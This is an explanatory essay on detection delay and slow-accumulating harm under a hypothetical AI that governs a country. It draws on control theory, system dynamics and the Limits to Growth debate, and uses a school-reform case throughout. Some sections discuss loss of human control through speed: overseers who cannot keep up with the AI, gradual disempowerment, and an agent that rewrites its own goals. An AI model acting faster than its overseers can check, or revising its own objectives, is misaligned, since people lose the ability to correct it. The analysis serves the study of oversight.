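# Slow-Accumulating Harms and Detection Delay When an AI Governs Quickly

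## What it means to govern faster than harm can be seen

Some harms caused by government decisions take decades to appear, and until they do, a government makes further decisions without knowing about them. A *governing AI*, meaning an artificial intelligence with authority to make and carry out public decisions, could change laws and services far faster than any parliament, but the harms would take just as long to appear. This is a concern even if the AI is well-meaning and mistaken only in small ways about what matters. Such mistakes could cause *slow-accumulating harm*, which is damage that builds up gradually across many people, with no single event that reveals it. No AI governs a country today, so most of the evidence comes by analogy from other fields, mainly control engineering, statistics and the history of technology.

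In a hypothetical case, a governing AI reorganises a nation's schools in one month, replacing most class teaching with individual tutoring because tutoring raises test scores. The scores do rise, but children spend much less of the day working things out with each other. Twenty years later those children, now adults, are slightly worse at working things out with other people. They leave jobs a little sooner and take more of their quarrels to court. No single adult can trace this to school, and nobody broke a rule or hid data.

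### The loop and its delays

A *feedback loop* is the cycle of acting, observing the result and adjusting the next action. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which takes its title from a book by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, divides a controller's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, whether the controller is a mouse looking for food or a government department trying to nudge an industry. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply Leveson's method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. A controller chooses actions, an actuator applies them to the process under control (*actuation*), and a sensor reports the state of that process. In the school case, the governing AI is the controller, the sensors are test results, surveys and employment records, and actuation is the order that rewrites every timetable in the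 country.

*Gain* is how strongly a controller responds to a given perceived error, per unit of time. Suppose test scores are five points below target. An AI that closes the whole gap in a month has 120 times the gain of a ministry that closes a tenth of it each year. A controller with gain K makes changes at the rate K × e(t − D), where e is the gap between the goal and the observed state, t is the present and D is the age of the observation. When D is small, a high gain just makes the correction faster. But when D is twenty years, the controller responds to the country as it was a generation ago, and control theory limits how large K can be before the corrections make swings larger instead of smaller.

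The delay has several parts, and no single remedy shortens all of them. The lengths below are assumptions made to allow the arithmetic.

| Stretch | In the school case | Assumed length |
|---|---|---|
| Harm builds up | Children grow up and enter working life | 20 years |
| Detection | Statisticians tell a small shift from ordinary variation | 2 years |
| Finding the cause | Researchers rule out housing, phones, the economy and other reforms | 3 years |
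| Deciding | The government weighs the evidence and picks a correction | 1 year |
| Undoing | Schools rehire and retrain teachers and rebuild classes | 4 years |

The first two rows make up the *detection delay*, the time from when a harm begins to when someone reliably notices it, which is 22 years here. All five rows make up the *total delay* of thirty years. A governing AI could cut the time spent deciding to minutes. It might also search for causes faster than human researchers, but its pace of reform makes them harder to find, because the same children lived through thousands of its other reforms and every school changed in the same month, so no region kept the old system for comparison. The twenty years in the first row are harder to shorten, because that is how long a six-year-old takes to turn twenty-six.

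### Speed times delay

The amount of change made before a correction takes hold equals the speed of change multiplied by the total delay. A car at 100 kilometres an hour, for example, covers about 42 metres in the second and a half before its driver touches the brake. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), an AI Impacts page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, uses the same example to point out that stopping distance includes reaction distance, so even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to react.

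Suppose a legislature makes 100 consequential changes a year and a governing AI makes 10,000. If a slow harm takes thirty years to detect and correct, the legislature will have made 3,000 changes by the time the first correction takes effect, and the AI will have made 300,000. If one change in a hundred causes such a harm, 30 harmful changes will be in force under the legislature and 3,000 under the AI.

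If each of those mistakes does a fixed amount of harm per year, the total harm by the first correction is the number of mistakes per year times the square of the delay in years, divided by two. That is 450 mistake-years for the legislature and 45,000 for the AI. Halving the speed would halve this total, and halving the delay would quarter it.

To have no more uncorrected changes in effect than the legislature does, the AI would have to complete the entire loop in a hundredth of the time, or under four months. Even if every stage after the first took no time, the AI would still make 200,000 changes while the first children grew up.

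An AI that makes changes a hundred times as fast as a legislature could make up for its speed with accuracy. If it erred a hundredth as often per change, it would leave as many mistakes in force. But the error rate for slow harms can't be measured until the results arrive twenty years later, and in the meantime the claim that it errs so rarely rests on prediction.

For a single reform, the delay before correction does more damage than the speed of the rollout. If 500,000 children start school each year, the one-month reorganisation brings 15 million of them into the flawed schools before the correction at year thirty. A legislature that phased in the same reform evenly over fifteen years would bring in 11.25 million, only a quarter fewer. Phasing in the reform also leaves some schools unchanged for a while, which helps researchers find the cause. But the main harm from governing quickly is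 the number of other mistakes that accumulate during the delay.

### Late, false and absent signals

Barrett and colleagues note that sensor feedback can be incorrect, missing or delayed. People often treat these faults as one problem, though each needs a different fix.

A late signal is accurate but arrives after the easiest time to act has passed. An example is a careful survey of 26-year-olds who started school under the new system. A false signal is misleading whenever it arrives. Schools might inflate their results, or the AI might take a real rise in test scores as proof that children are doing well in general. A signal is absent when, for example, no office ever asks adults how well they work together, so harm to that ability goes unrecorded.

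Audits help against false signals, and a new survey can fill in a missing one, but neither makes a harm that takes a whole childhood to appear show up sooner. These problems also interact. Good test scores can lead officials to dismiss early complaints, which lengthens the delay, and a missing signal becomes a late one when somebody finally looks. But the danger in governing fast comes from the delay itself, and would remain even if every harm were measured accurately.

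### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that "human action is a feedback action", so the power to change a machine's course does not protect people who lack the information to use it. He gave the example of locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he gets no signal from them about where his limbs are. In his other examples, the information arrives too late. A driver's car hits a wall before he can react, and the owner of a bottle factory running at maximum output goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The number of unsold bottles is the rate of production multiplied by the delay, which is six months of output. Wiener relied on examples rather than measurements, but the factory fits a governing AI well because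 the system ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked.

At about the same time, Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, founded system dynamics, which models firms and economies as stocks (quantities that accumulate) and flows (the rates at which stocks fill or drain), with delays between them. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, draws on two later writers in that tradition, John Sterman and Donella Meadows, to argue that harm from AI is often delayed, displaced and amplified by feedback, and that some paths become impossible to reverse. He concludes that regulators should treat each rule as an intervention to watch and revise. His white paper presents no data, and it is about regulating AI, so it applies to government *by* AI only by extension.

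The best-known statement of the problem is in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), whose central passage Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so; "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time the harms were plain, too many other things depended on the existing design. Collingridge called this *entrenchment* and advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can find a mistake quickly and remove it at little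 expense. In the terms used above, such decisions have a short total delay and a small entry in the last row of the table.

Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that someone who cannot foresee consequences at all cannot judge how much to spend on it. The mistakes might be trivial, or the goal might be urgent enough to justify a plan that is hard to change. This objection is strong against Collingridge's strongest claim, that prediction is hopeless early on, but weaker in the school case. Croy himself allows that slow development and easy correction become reasonable where people can predict the dangers at least roughly, and anyone can predict that schooling shapes adults, even if nobody can say how a given reform will do so.

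Regulators have controlled risky technologies better than the dilemma suggests. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control usually lagged and then caught up. For example, countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The article attributes much of this success to familiar physical mechanisms, such as the chemistry of exhaust, which is understood even when the machine is new. It adds that this approach works only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly while the rules catch up. It counts risks that depend on behavioural, social or political responses among the hard cases. School reform and much else that governments do involve risks of this kind.

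AI Impacts applies these ideas to advanced AI in a four-step argument. First, AI may produce very rapid change. Second, faster change leaves people less able to exert meaningful control, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and adjust. Third, the pace could grow until human involvement is negligible. Fourth, a future that people have no continuing part in choosing is likely to be bad by human standards. AI Impacts presents this as an argument about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and lists several replies. One is that the burden of proof for so rare an event should be high. Another is that the argument seems to apply to a wide range of technologies and may not identify the ones worth worrying about.

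The school case needs only the first two steps and ends in a far smaller harm, so it requires less proof. Multiplying speed by delay also partly answers the complaint about range, since it identifies activities where both numbers are large. The reply that AI will speed up the detection of problems as well as their creation is harder to dismiss. On the figures above, though, detection would have to become a hundred times faster to match the rise in the pace of change.

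### When the government is the fast party

Most writing about technology and the state describes government as slower than technology. *Engineering a Safer World* quotes a passage in which Leveson notes that standards can take years to develop or change and may trail current practice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the lag as an inequality in which the interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems is shorter than the time needed to assess them and respond. They add that such a lag does not establish failure, since existing restrictions may already cover a change and developers can postpone it. The natural remedy for a slow regulator is to make it faster.

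When an AI governs, it makes decisions quickly, but their results still arrive slowly. Faster decisions cure regulatory lag, but they also increase the number of changes whose results are not yet known, and they do not shorten the twenty-year wait for those results. The inequality still fits if we read "reforms" in place of "AI updates". The Sienickis' caution that the size and nature of changes matter alongside their frequency also applies, since ten thousand changes to the layout of official forms would harm hardly anyone.

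Private technologies mostly spread because people choose them, so researchers can compare those who adopt them with those who don't. A law can reach everyone on the day it takes effect, leaving no unaffected group to compare.

When an industry moves faster than its harms can be seen, someone outside it has the authority to stop it, but a governing AI holds that authority itself. Voters, courts or a cabinet with a veto would form an outer control loop around the AI's own. Barrett and colleagues point out that a controller much slower than the system it oversees may have to act on predictions, and that its predictions about a complex, fast AI may be poor. The time the AI waits to see the results of its reforms is then added to the time the people above it need to understand what it has done. If those people stop trying to keep up, the outcome begins to resemble what AI safety researchers call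 gradual disempowerment.

A governing AI might correct its mistakes faster than the governments it replaced. *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses that late control fails partly because interests grow up around a technology and defend it, and *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, one of which concerns power and actors. With no election to fight and no donors to please, a governing AI might reverse a policy on the day the evidence arrived. In the school case, that could save the year allotted to deciding, but not the four years schools need to rehire and retrain teachers. The delay would still be twenty-nine years, during which the AI would have made 290,000 changes.

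## Control theory: how delay limits the speed of correction

A governing AI would keep correcting its mistakes year after year, and corrections based on old information can cause new problems.

### The simplest delayed loop

Write x for the gap between how things are and how they should be, and b for the gain, here the share of the perceived gap that the controller closes each year. (These are the e and K of the earlier formula.) With fresh information the gap shrinks at the rate b × x and fades smoothly to zero, however large b is. With information D years old, the equation becomes

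x′(t) = −b × x(t − D)

where x′ is the rate at which the gap changes. The outcome depends only on bD, the gain multiplied by the delay, and *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) sets out the thresholds. If bD is at most 1/e, about 0.37 (e is now the constant 2.718), the gap closes without ever passing zero. Between 0.37 and π/2, about 1.57, the gap passes zero and swings back and forth, but the swings die away. Above 1.57 they grow. *Oscillations and temporal signalling in cells* offers an everyday picture of the overshoot: a person walks towards a mark on the ground, takes a moment to realise that they have reached it, and so steps past it.

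The lower threshold is the point beyond which the gap can no longer shrink at a steady rate r. Substituting x = exp(−rt) into the equation gives b = r × exp(−rD), and the right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.37/D when r = 1/D. If b is larger than that, no steady rate of shrinking fits the equation, so the gap has to cross zero. The upper threshold is the point at which the gap swings without growing or fading. This requires the delay to be exactly a quarter of a cycle, which happens at bD = π/2. The controller then pushes hardest just as the gap reaches zero, because it is responding to the peak a quarter of a cycle earlier.

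With a ten-year delay, a government that closes more than 3.7% of the perceived gap each year will overshoot, and one that closes more than 15.7% will make things steadily worse. The table shows the level of a harm that had been at 100 for at least ten years when correction began. Negative numbers are overcorrections.

| Share of perceived gap closed each year | bD | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
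| 3.6% | 0.36 | 64 after 10 years, 34 after 20, 17 after 30; never crosses zero |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0 after 10 years, −50 after 20, +24 around year 43, then smaller swings |
| 20% | 2.0 | −100 after 10 years, −150 after 15, +208 around year 34, then larger swings |

In the middle row, the government reaches its goal by year ten, but its figures still show the old harm, so it keeps correcting for another ten years and overshoots by 50. The cautious government in the top row doesn't overshoot, but a sixth of the harm remains after thirty years.

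In the school case, where the total delay is thirty years, correction overshoots if it closes more than 1.2% of the perceived gap a year and becomes unstable above 5.2%. The ministry that closes a tenth of the gap each year would therefore be unstable if it corrected slow harms at that rate. An AI that corrects at a rate of 100% of the perceived gap per month would overshoot if its information were more than 11 days old and become unstable if it were more than 48 days old.

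These thresholds are cautious in one respect. Real harms don't all appear after exactly ten years, and Bernard and Crauste (2014) proved in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* that spreading a delay out around the same average never makes a stable loop unstable. The rule in the equation is also crude, because it doesn't account for corrections already made whose results haven't arrived yet.

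Applying these equations to governments is an analogy. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) makes this analogy explicitly. It derives a critical delay of this kind in a model of civilisations and interprets it as the point where an institution responds too late to steady anything. This interpretation of the mathematics doesn't rest on historical data.

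### Harms that feed on themselves

So far the harm has stayed put while the government waited. Some harms grow. Adults who are bad at settling quarrels may raise children who are worse at it, and distrust gives people reasons for more distrust. If a harm grows at a rate p in proportion to its size, the equation gains a term:

x′(t) = p × x(t) − b × x(t − D)

Now b has to be greater than p, or the harm outgrows the correction, but b still can't be too large, for the same reason as before. At the upper limit on b, the gap swings steadily with a frequency ω that satisfies tan(ωD) = ω/p. The tangent of an angle between zero and a quarter-turn is greater than the angle itself, so this equation has a solution only if pD is below 1. If pD is 1 or more, no value of b works.

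A harm that doubles every five years has a growth rate p of about 0.139 per year. With a one-year delay, any gain between 14% and 148% a year will bring it under control. With a five-year delay, the range narrows to between 14% and 23%, and a government that didn't know the growth rate well could easily choose a gain that is too low or too high. The range disappears when the delay reaches 7.2 years, so a government with a ten-year delay can't control this harm by proportional correction, however strongly it responds.

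A more complex rule, such as one that also responds to how fast the gap is changing, can do better. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, studied how much better. They considered every controller that is linear (its response scales with what it observes) and time-invariant (its rule never changes). They assumed the designer doesn't know the exact delay, so one controller has to work for every delay from zero up to some maximum. They proved that this maximum is finite whenever the uncontrolled system has a growing mode or a steady oscillation. For a single growth rate p, the limit is 2/p, or 14.4 years for the harm that doubles every five years.

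*Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) notes that this type of bound is exact in a few special cases and loose in general, and Ringh (2018) calls the exact maximum for general systems an unsolved problem. Middleton and Miller built a controller that comes arbitrarily close to the 14.4-year limit, but warned that it may be too sensitive to small errors for practical use. Their result also means that a government with a thirty-year delay can't use a fixed linear rule to control any harm that doubles in less than about ten years. With simple proportional correction, the harm must take at least 21 years to double.

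Harms that persist without growing are much easier to deal with. Middleton and Miller showed that if nothing in the system grows or oscillates by itself, then for any delay, however long, some linear controller can tolerate it. In the first equation, for example, a government can always choose a b small enough for the delay, if it is willing to correct the harm more slowly.

The bound also doesn't apply to controllers whose rules change over time. Earlier work that Middleton and Miller cite showed that a linear controller with a periodically changing rule can be designed to tolerate a delay of any length. This result may not carry over to a governing AI. The AI would certainly change its rules, but it would revise its own methods as it goes, while those controllers change on a schedule that engineers worked out in advance for a known system.

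Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, modelled this kind of self-revision as an AI agent inside a control loop that can adjust its own settings, switch strategies, reorganise its workflow and rewrite its goals. Each of these changes uses up part of a single "stability budget", and so does delay. The system is guaranteed to settle if its natural rate of settling exceeds the total used. In their simulated example with no delay, the formula required an average of 1.3 seconds between switches of strategy, and the simulation became unstable below about 1.2. Longer delays increased the required interval. By analogy, a government working on old information would have to change course less often. A system that doesn't meet Eslami and Yu's condition may still be stable, and they concede that the condition may be hard to verify for complex decision processes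 such as those built on large language models.

### Calming some disturbances makes others worse

A government also has to deal with disturbances from outside the loop, such as recessions and baby booms, and feedback can't dampen all of them. For each frequency of disturbance, engineers divide the size of its effect with the controller by its size without the controller. A ratio below one means the controller helps, and a ratio above one means it hurts. In the 1940s Hendrik Bode showed that for a stable system, the logarithms of these ratios add up to zero over all frequencies, so a controller that dampens disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. If the system has growing modes of its own, the total is positive, and the controller amplifies more than it dampens.

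Stein (2003), a control engineer who worked on aircraft, compares the designer's job to digging a ditch, because the dirt always piles up somewhere else. Engineers also compare this tradeoff to a waterbed, and *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) sums it up as "there is no free lunch".

In the ten-year loop, dampening slow disturbances amplifies some faster ones. A government that closes 3.6% of the perceived gap each year dampens disturbances lasting more than about 146 years. It amplifies those lasting between roughly 20 and 146 years, and makes a sixty-year swing 38% larger than if it had done nothing. Raising the rate to 10% dampens disturbances as short as 85 years, but makes a 45-year swing three times as large. No setting of this simple rule dampens an ordinary business cycle, because the information arrives after the cycle has turned.

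Stein argues that a controller that reduces disturbances at some frequencies can't make the resulting amplification negligible by spreading it thinly over very high frequencies. Every real system has a limited range of frequencies over which its controller works predictably, and both the reduction and the amplification have to fit inside that range. His example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that was highly unstable at low speeds. Several teams tried to design a controller that met the usual military safety margins. Bode's integral shows that none could have succeeded with the available hardware, and the aircraft flew only because it had special permission to fall short of those margins.

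After that experience, Stein's rule of thumb was that a controller should be able to act at least ten times as fast as the instability it is meant to control. If a loop with delay D can act at a speed of roughly 1/D, the total delay for a harm that doubles every five years should be under nine months. The conversion is rough, and aircraft are much better understood than societies, so governments probably need a wider margin.

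### Acting on a forecast

Delay does less damage if the controller doesn't wait for results. In 1957 the electrical engineer Otto Smith proposed a controller that contains a model of the system and acts on the model's predictions. MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time* uses a shower as an example. The controller predicts what water temperature a given knob setting will produce and adjusts the knob straight away. It also keeps a second prediction that includes the delay, compares this with the temperature of the water that actually comes out, and uses any difference in its next adjustment.

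In the school case, an AI using a *Smith predictor* would forecast how today's lessons will affect the children at twenty-six and change the lessons at once if the forecast looked bad. Twenty years later, it would compare the real adults with its forecast and correct for the error. The predictor therefore removes the delay only for effects that the model includes. If the model leaves out how children learn to get along with each other, the forecast for the reformed schools will look excellent even if the reforms harm that learning, and the AI will not discover the harm until the children have grown up.

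A Smith predictor, which uses a model of a process to compensate for its delay, can do more harm than good if the model gets the delay wrong. In the 2018 conference paper *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?*, Grimholt and Skogestad compared the predictor with the process industry's standard controllers on four simulated processes, holding safety margins equal. On a process that was pure delay, the predictor performed 2% to 11% better than the standard controller. On the other three, a standard controller that also responds to the rate of change beat it. The original predictor does not work on processes that simply accumulate, as many slow harms do.

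They also tested what happens when the model has the wrong delay. In one tightly tuned case with a modelled delay of 1, the loop became unstable if the true delay was between 0.34 and 0.55, between 1.48 and 1.85, or above 2.38. A standard controller becomes unstable only when the delay is longer than expected, but the tightly tuned predictor can also become unstable when it is shorter. If the modelled delay were ten years, the unstable ranges would be 3.4 to 5.5 years, 14.8 to 18.5 years, and anything over 23.8 years. Lowering the gain removes these ranges, but it also removes most of the predictor's advantage.

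Grimholt and Skogestad conclude that engineers can safely forget the Smith predictor. Their conclusion depends on the processes they studied and on the predictor's original design, so it remains unclear whether a far more capable AI could forecast well enough to be an exception. To govern, though, it would have to forecast decades of social change as well as the lag itself.

### When people respond to the correction

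The people under a government watch what it does and change their behaviour, while water in a pipe does not. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, built this into a model of an institution that punishes misbehaviour on the basis of old information. A share x of the population behaves in a way that Itkin calls radical. Radicals gain an advantage a over everyone else but risk a punishment that costs them C. The probability of punishment, p(x), depends on how many radicals there were some time Δ ago, and it rises from near zero to near one around a threshold. (This p is a probability and has nothing to do with the growth rate above.) The share then changes as

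x′(t) = x(t) × (1 − x(t)) × [a − C × p(x(t − Δ))]

The population is in balance at the share x* where the expected punishment exactly cancels the advantage. If punishment is immediate, the balance is always stable. With a delay, small departures from it obey the same simple equation as before, with the gain b equal to C × x*(1 − x*) times the slope of p at that point. So the balance breaks down at the same value, bΔ = π/2, and the critical delay is

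Δc = π / [2 × k × a × x*(1 − x*) × (1 − a/C)]

Here k is the *sharpness* of the institution's response. An institution with a high k tolerates almost everything below the threshold and punishes almost everyone above it, while one with a low k raises the pressure gradually. Sharper responses shorten the critical delay. With Itkin's example values (a = 2, C = 7, k = 10), the critical delay is 0.47 time units, and halving k to 5 nearly doubles it, to 0.88. In this model, an institution can cause instability by switching more abruptly between tolerance and punishment, even if it doesn't act more often or punish more harshly.

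Itkin then replaced the equation with a simulation of 240 agents in six loosely connected communities, running it 50 times per setting for 500 steps each. The agents chose between loyal, moderate and radical behaviour, and were of three types. Fixed agents chose at random and ignored the institution. Reactive agents became more radical whenever the alarm was low and remembered nothing. Learning agents kept a running estimate of how well each action had paid off, including past punishments. Itkin counted a run as a runaway if the share of radicals rose above 40% at any point in its second half.

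| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents show the effect most clearly, since all their runs were stable without delay. With a delay of two steps, 90% were stable, and with three steps, 62% ran away. Memory helped the learning agents, which had been punished often enough that they did not exploit every quiet spell. But only about 42% of their runs were stable without delay. In a separate test with learning agents and a fixed delay of 15 steps, raising the sharpness k from 3 to 40 increased the share of runaways from 16% to 64%, with most of the increase before k reached 10.

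With fixed agents, the system never ran away at any delay, because nothing the institution did changed their behaviour. A late correction can cause swings only if the people it targets respond to it. The children in the school case are more like the fixed agents, since they don't look for gaps in enforcement, so Itkin's model fits tax rules, benefit fraud or content moderation better than it fits slow harms that nobody intends.

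The word "runaway" also makes the results sound worse than they are. Itkin proved that in the equation, the swings start small, grow gradually as the delay increases past the critical point, and stay within bounds. In the simulated runaways, the average share of radicals in the second half of a run never exceeded 30%. The figures depend on the 40% cut-off. At a delay of 20 steps, every run with reactive agents counted as a runaway under a 30% cut-off, but only 64% did under a 50% cut-off, though the order of the three types stayed the same. Itkin deliberately chose settings sharp enough to produce instability, and the learning agents were very simple.

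Delay doesn't always have this effect. Itkin cites a 2012 paper by Iijima, who found a class of models in which the balance stays stable however long the delay is. Whether delay does harm depends on how people respond to incentives, and for most government policies nobody has measured that closely enough to know which model applies.

Itkin also tested a regulator that learned by trial and error how much force to apply, using the same stale information. Runaways fell from 32% to 20% of runs, but smaller oscillations rose from 32% to 40%. Itkin says the improvement could be chance, with only 50 runs per setting. If it is real, a learning regulator with old information turns large swings into smaller ones without restoring stability, and a learning AI in government might do no better.

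### Why delay alone does not make harm permanent

In the first equation, the government corrects a gap of −50 at the same speed and with the same effort as a gap of +50, and it eventually closes either one if bD is below 1.57. Even when the swings grow, the gap keeps passing back through zero. Linear theory of this kind does not explain why a harm might become permanent, so the claim that delayed correction leads to irreversible damage needs another assumption. One candidate is a quantity that accumulates but does not drain, which stock-and-flow models can represent.

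Another limit is how strongly a government can act. Stein points out that no controller with limited strength or speed can stabilize an unstable system from every starting point. In a simulation of the X-29, the aircraft overshot small pilot commands by about 100% and then settled. A slightly larger command drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and the aircraft diverged. Stein cites press reports that attributed the crash of a Swedish Gripen prototype on landing in February 1989 to a similar limit.

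The same arithmetic applies to a harm that doubles every five years. Suppose the government can remove at most 5 units of it a year. Once the harm passes about 36 units, it grows by more than 5 units a year, so the government can no longer reduce it. The harm quadruples over a ten-year delay, so if it is above about 9 units when the delay begins, it will be too large to reduce by the time the government responds.

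## Stock-and-flow models: overshoot and the loss of the way back

A harm becomes permanent when something accumulates and can no longer drain away. Forrester's stock-and-flow models represent this directly. The simplest has one stock, one inflow and one outflow, like a bathtub with the tap running and the plug out.

### Harm that keeps rising after its source stops

A stock rises as long as its inflow exceeds its outflow, even while the inflow is falling. Suppose a harm grows by 10 units a year and 2% of it fades each year. After thirty years it stands at about 226 units, and about 4.5 units fade each year. If a government then halves the inflow to 5, the harm keeps rising towards 250. It falls only if the government cuts the inflow below 4.5. Officials who expected the harm to shrink along with its source might wrongly conclude that they had cut the wrong thing.

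A harm may keep rising even after its source stops completely, because some of it is still on its way. Dutch farmers treated potato and flower-bulb fields with a soil disinfectant from the 1960s until a ban in 1990. A contaminant in it seeps slowly down into groundwater, where, as far as scientists know, it never breaks down. Meadows, Randers and Meadows (2004), in *Limits to Growth*, report a 1991 forecast that the concentration in groundwater would not peak until 2020, thirty years after the ban, although the concentration in the upper soil had already dropped quickly. Another forecast, for a single watershed, put the contamination at up to fifty times the European drinking-water standard, lasting at least a century.

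In the school case, the slow passage is childhood. This example assumes that one year in the reformed schools is enough to cause the damage, which shows at age 26. When the correction takes hold in year 30, 5 million affected people have reached that age. Another 10 million are younger and keep turning 26 for twenty more years, so the number of people showing the damage triples to 15 million by year 50. A survey in year 30 would therefore find only a third of the eventual harm. After year 50, only deaths reduce the number. If everyone lives to 80, the first of these people die in year 74 and the last in year 104.

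### When overshoot becomes collapse

*Limits to Growth* (2004) updates *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a computer model called World3 to study how a growing world economy meets the planet's limits. The update traces every overshoot to three causes: rapid change, a limit the system cannot safely pass, and a delay or mistake in noticing the limit and responding to it.

Its claim that these causes are "necessary and sufficient" is too strong unless "rapid" means rapid compared with the delay. As the delay thresholds showed, a controller that corrects gently enough never overshoots. Likewise, in the book's own example, a driver with a fogged windscreen relies on a passenger to spot a red light, and drives past it unless he has slowed down to allow for the delay.

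A governing AI would bring the rapid change, and slow-accumulating harms would bring the delay. The limit is harder to identify. A fishery has a maximum sustainable catch, but nobody knows how many new rules a year people can absorb before they stop relying on any of them.

Existing stocks hide an overshoot while it happens. As long as old trees remain, loggers can cut more wood than a forest grows, and the larger the original forest, the longer they can continue. In year thirty of the school case, about thirty of the forty year-groups aged 26 to 65 went to the old schools, so workplaces and courts still rely mostly on skills that the new schools have stopped teaching.

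The result of an overshoot depends on whether the damage repairs itself. New England has several times had more sawmills than its forests could supply. Each time, the mills closed, the trees grew back over decades, and the overbuilding began again. Overgrazed grassland may not recover. Once animals eat the grass down to its roots, soil blows away, less grass grows, and still more soil blows away until the pasture is desert. *Limits to Growth* calls such processes erosion loops. They can turn an overshoot into a collapse, where otherwise it would lead to swings that usually die down.

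World3 includes a loop in which pollution damages nature's ability to absorb pollution, and a simplified version shows why timing matters. Suppose 20% of a pollutant breaks down each year when there is little of it, and this share falls steadily to zero as the stock approaches 200 units. Breakdown peaks at 10 units a year, when the stock is 100, so if emissions stay at 12 units a year, the stock keeps growing.

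If a government cuts emissions to 8 units a year when the stock is 140, the stock shrinks to about 55, because 8.4 units a year still break down. If it makes the same cut four and a half years later, when the stock is 160, only 6.4 units a year break down and the stock keeps rising. Once the stock reaches 200, even ending emissions entirely won't bring it down.

A government's capacity to recover consists largely of people. In the school case, it includes the teachers who know how to run a whole class. They become tutors after the reform and gradually retire. If none are left by year thirty, the four years allowed for rebuilding the schools will be too few. Meadows, Randers and Meadows warn that erosion is hard to quantify because it appears only under stress, and hard to stop by the time it is obvious.

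### How the model has fared against data

World3 tracks stocks such as population, industrial capital, farmland and persistent pollution, which change through flows such as births, investment and erosion. The 1972 team ran it from 1900 to 2100 under twelve sets of assumptions. Most runs ended in overshoot and collapse, and researchers have compared several of them with what has happened since.

Graham Turner, in comparisons published between 2008 and 2014, found that the world was following the "business as usual" run, which ends in collapse. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, made the same kind of comparison with the 2004 version of the model. She compared ten variables with four runs and counted how often each run fitted best.

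| Run | Assumptions | Ending | Times it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Double resources | Twice the non-renewable resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Double resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, and a society that stops pursuing growth | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

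The counts add up to more than ten because several runs often tied. Of the two that fitted best, one ends in collapse and the other does not, and Herrington concluded that the data leave open which outcome to expect. The runs hardly differ before 2020, so a good fit up to then is weak evidence for any one run over the others, or for World3 over a simple continuation of past trends.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight data series covering up to fifty years. The total error fell by 18%, from 0.332 to 0.272, and the recalibrated model still overshot and collapsed. The fit improved for five of the series and worsened for three, including human welfare. An 18% improvement is modest with so many parameters to adjust, and a closer match to years of growth doesn't test the model's prediction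 of the decline that follows.

One of the largest adjustments was to the delay between a pollutant's release and its harmful effect, which the recalibration lengthened from 20 years in the 2004 model to more than 110. This made pollution peak about half a century later. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peaks is unreliable. They add that the model's relationships hold only while the curves are rising, because those relationships would change in a collapsing society.

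Critics raised the same problem from the start. According to Resources for the Future's *Limits to the Growth Debate*, two of the organization's economists, Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker, wrote on the day of the 1972 launch that the results were "very sensitive" to uncertain assumptions. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) still questions whether a model this complex can project trends so far ahead. Nebel and colleagues reply that every variation they tried produced overshoot and collapse. But they varied only the model's numbers, so their result can't answer critics who object to its structure.

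Economists made that objection. MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020) quotes William Nordhaus, who complained in 1973 that Forrester, whose earlier world model was the basis for World3, was "content with subjective plausibility" where most scientists would require empirical tests. According to Nordhaus, Forrester also forecast that the world's material standard of living would peak in 1990, which it did not. (Critics often accuse the 1972 book of predicting that resources would run out by 1990, but Herrington notes that its runs turn down only after 2000.)

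Others, such as Robert Solow, objected that World3 has no price mechanism. As a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it or find a substitute. In *A Synopsis*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows answer that World3 already lets markets allocate investment almost without delay, and that the model still tends to collapse even with the most effective technology that seems possible. Herrington adds that taxes on pollution and scarce resources remain far below their social cost. By 1992 Nordhaus had narrowed the dispute to measurable quantities, such as how far capital and labour can replace natural resources. The Old Canard (2014) quotes his conclusion that these questions "cannot be settled solely by theorizing".

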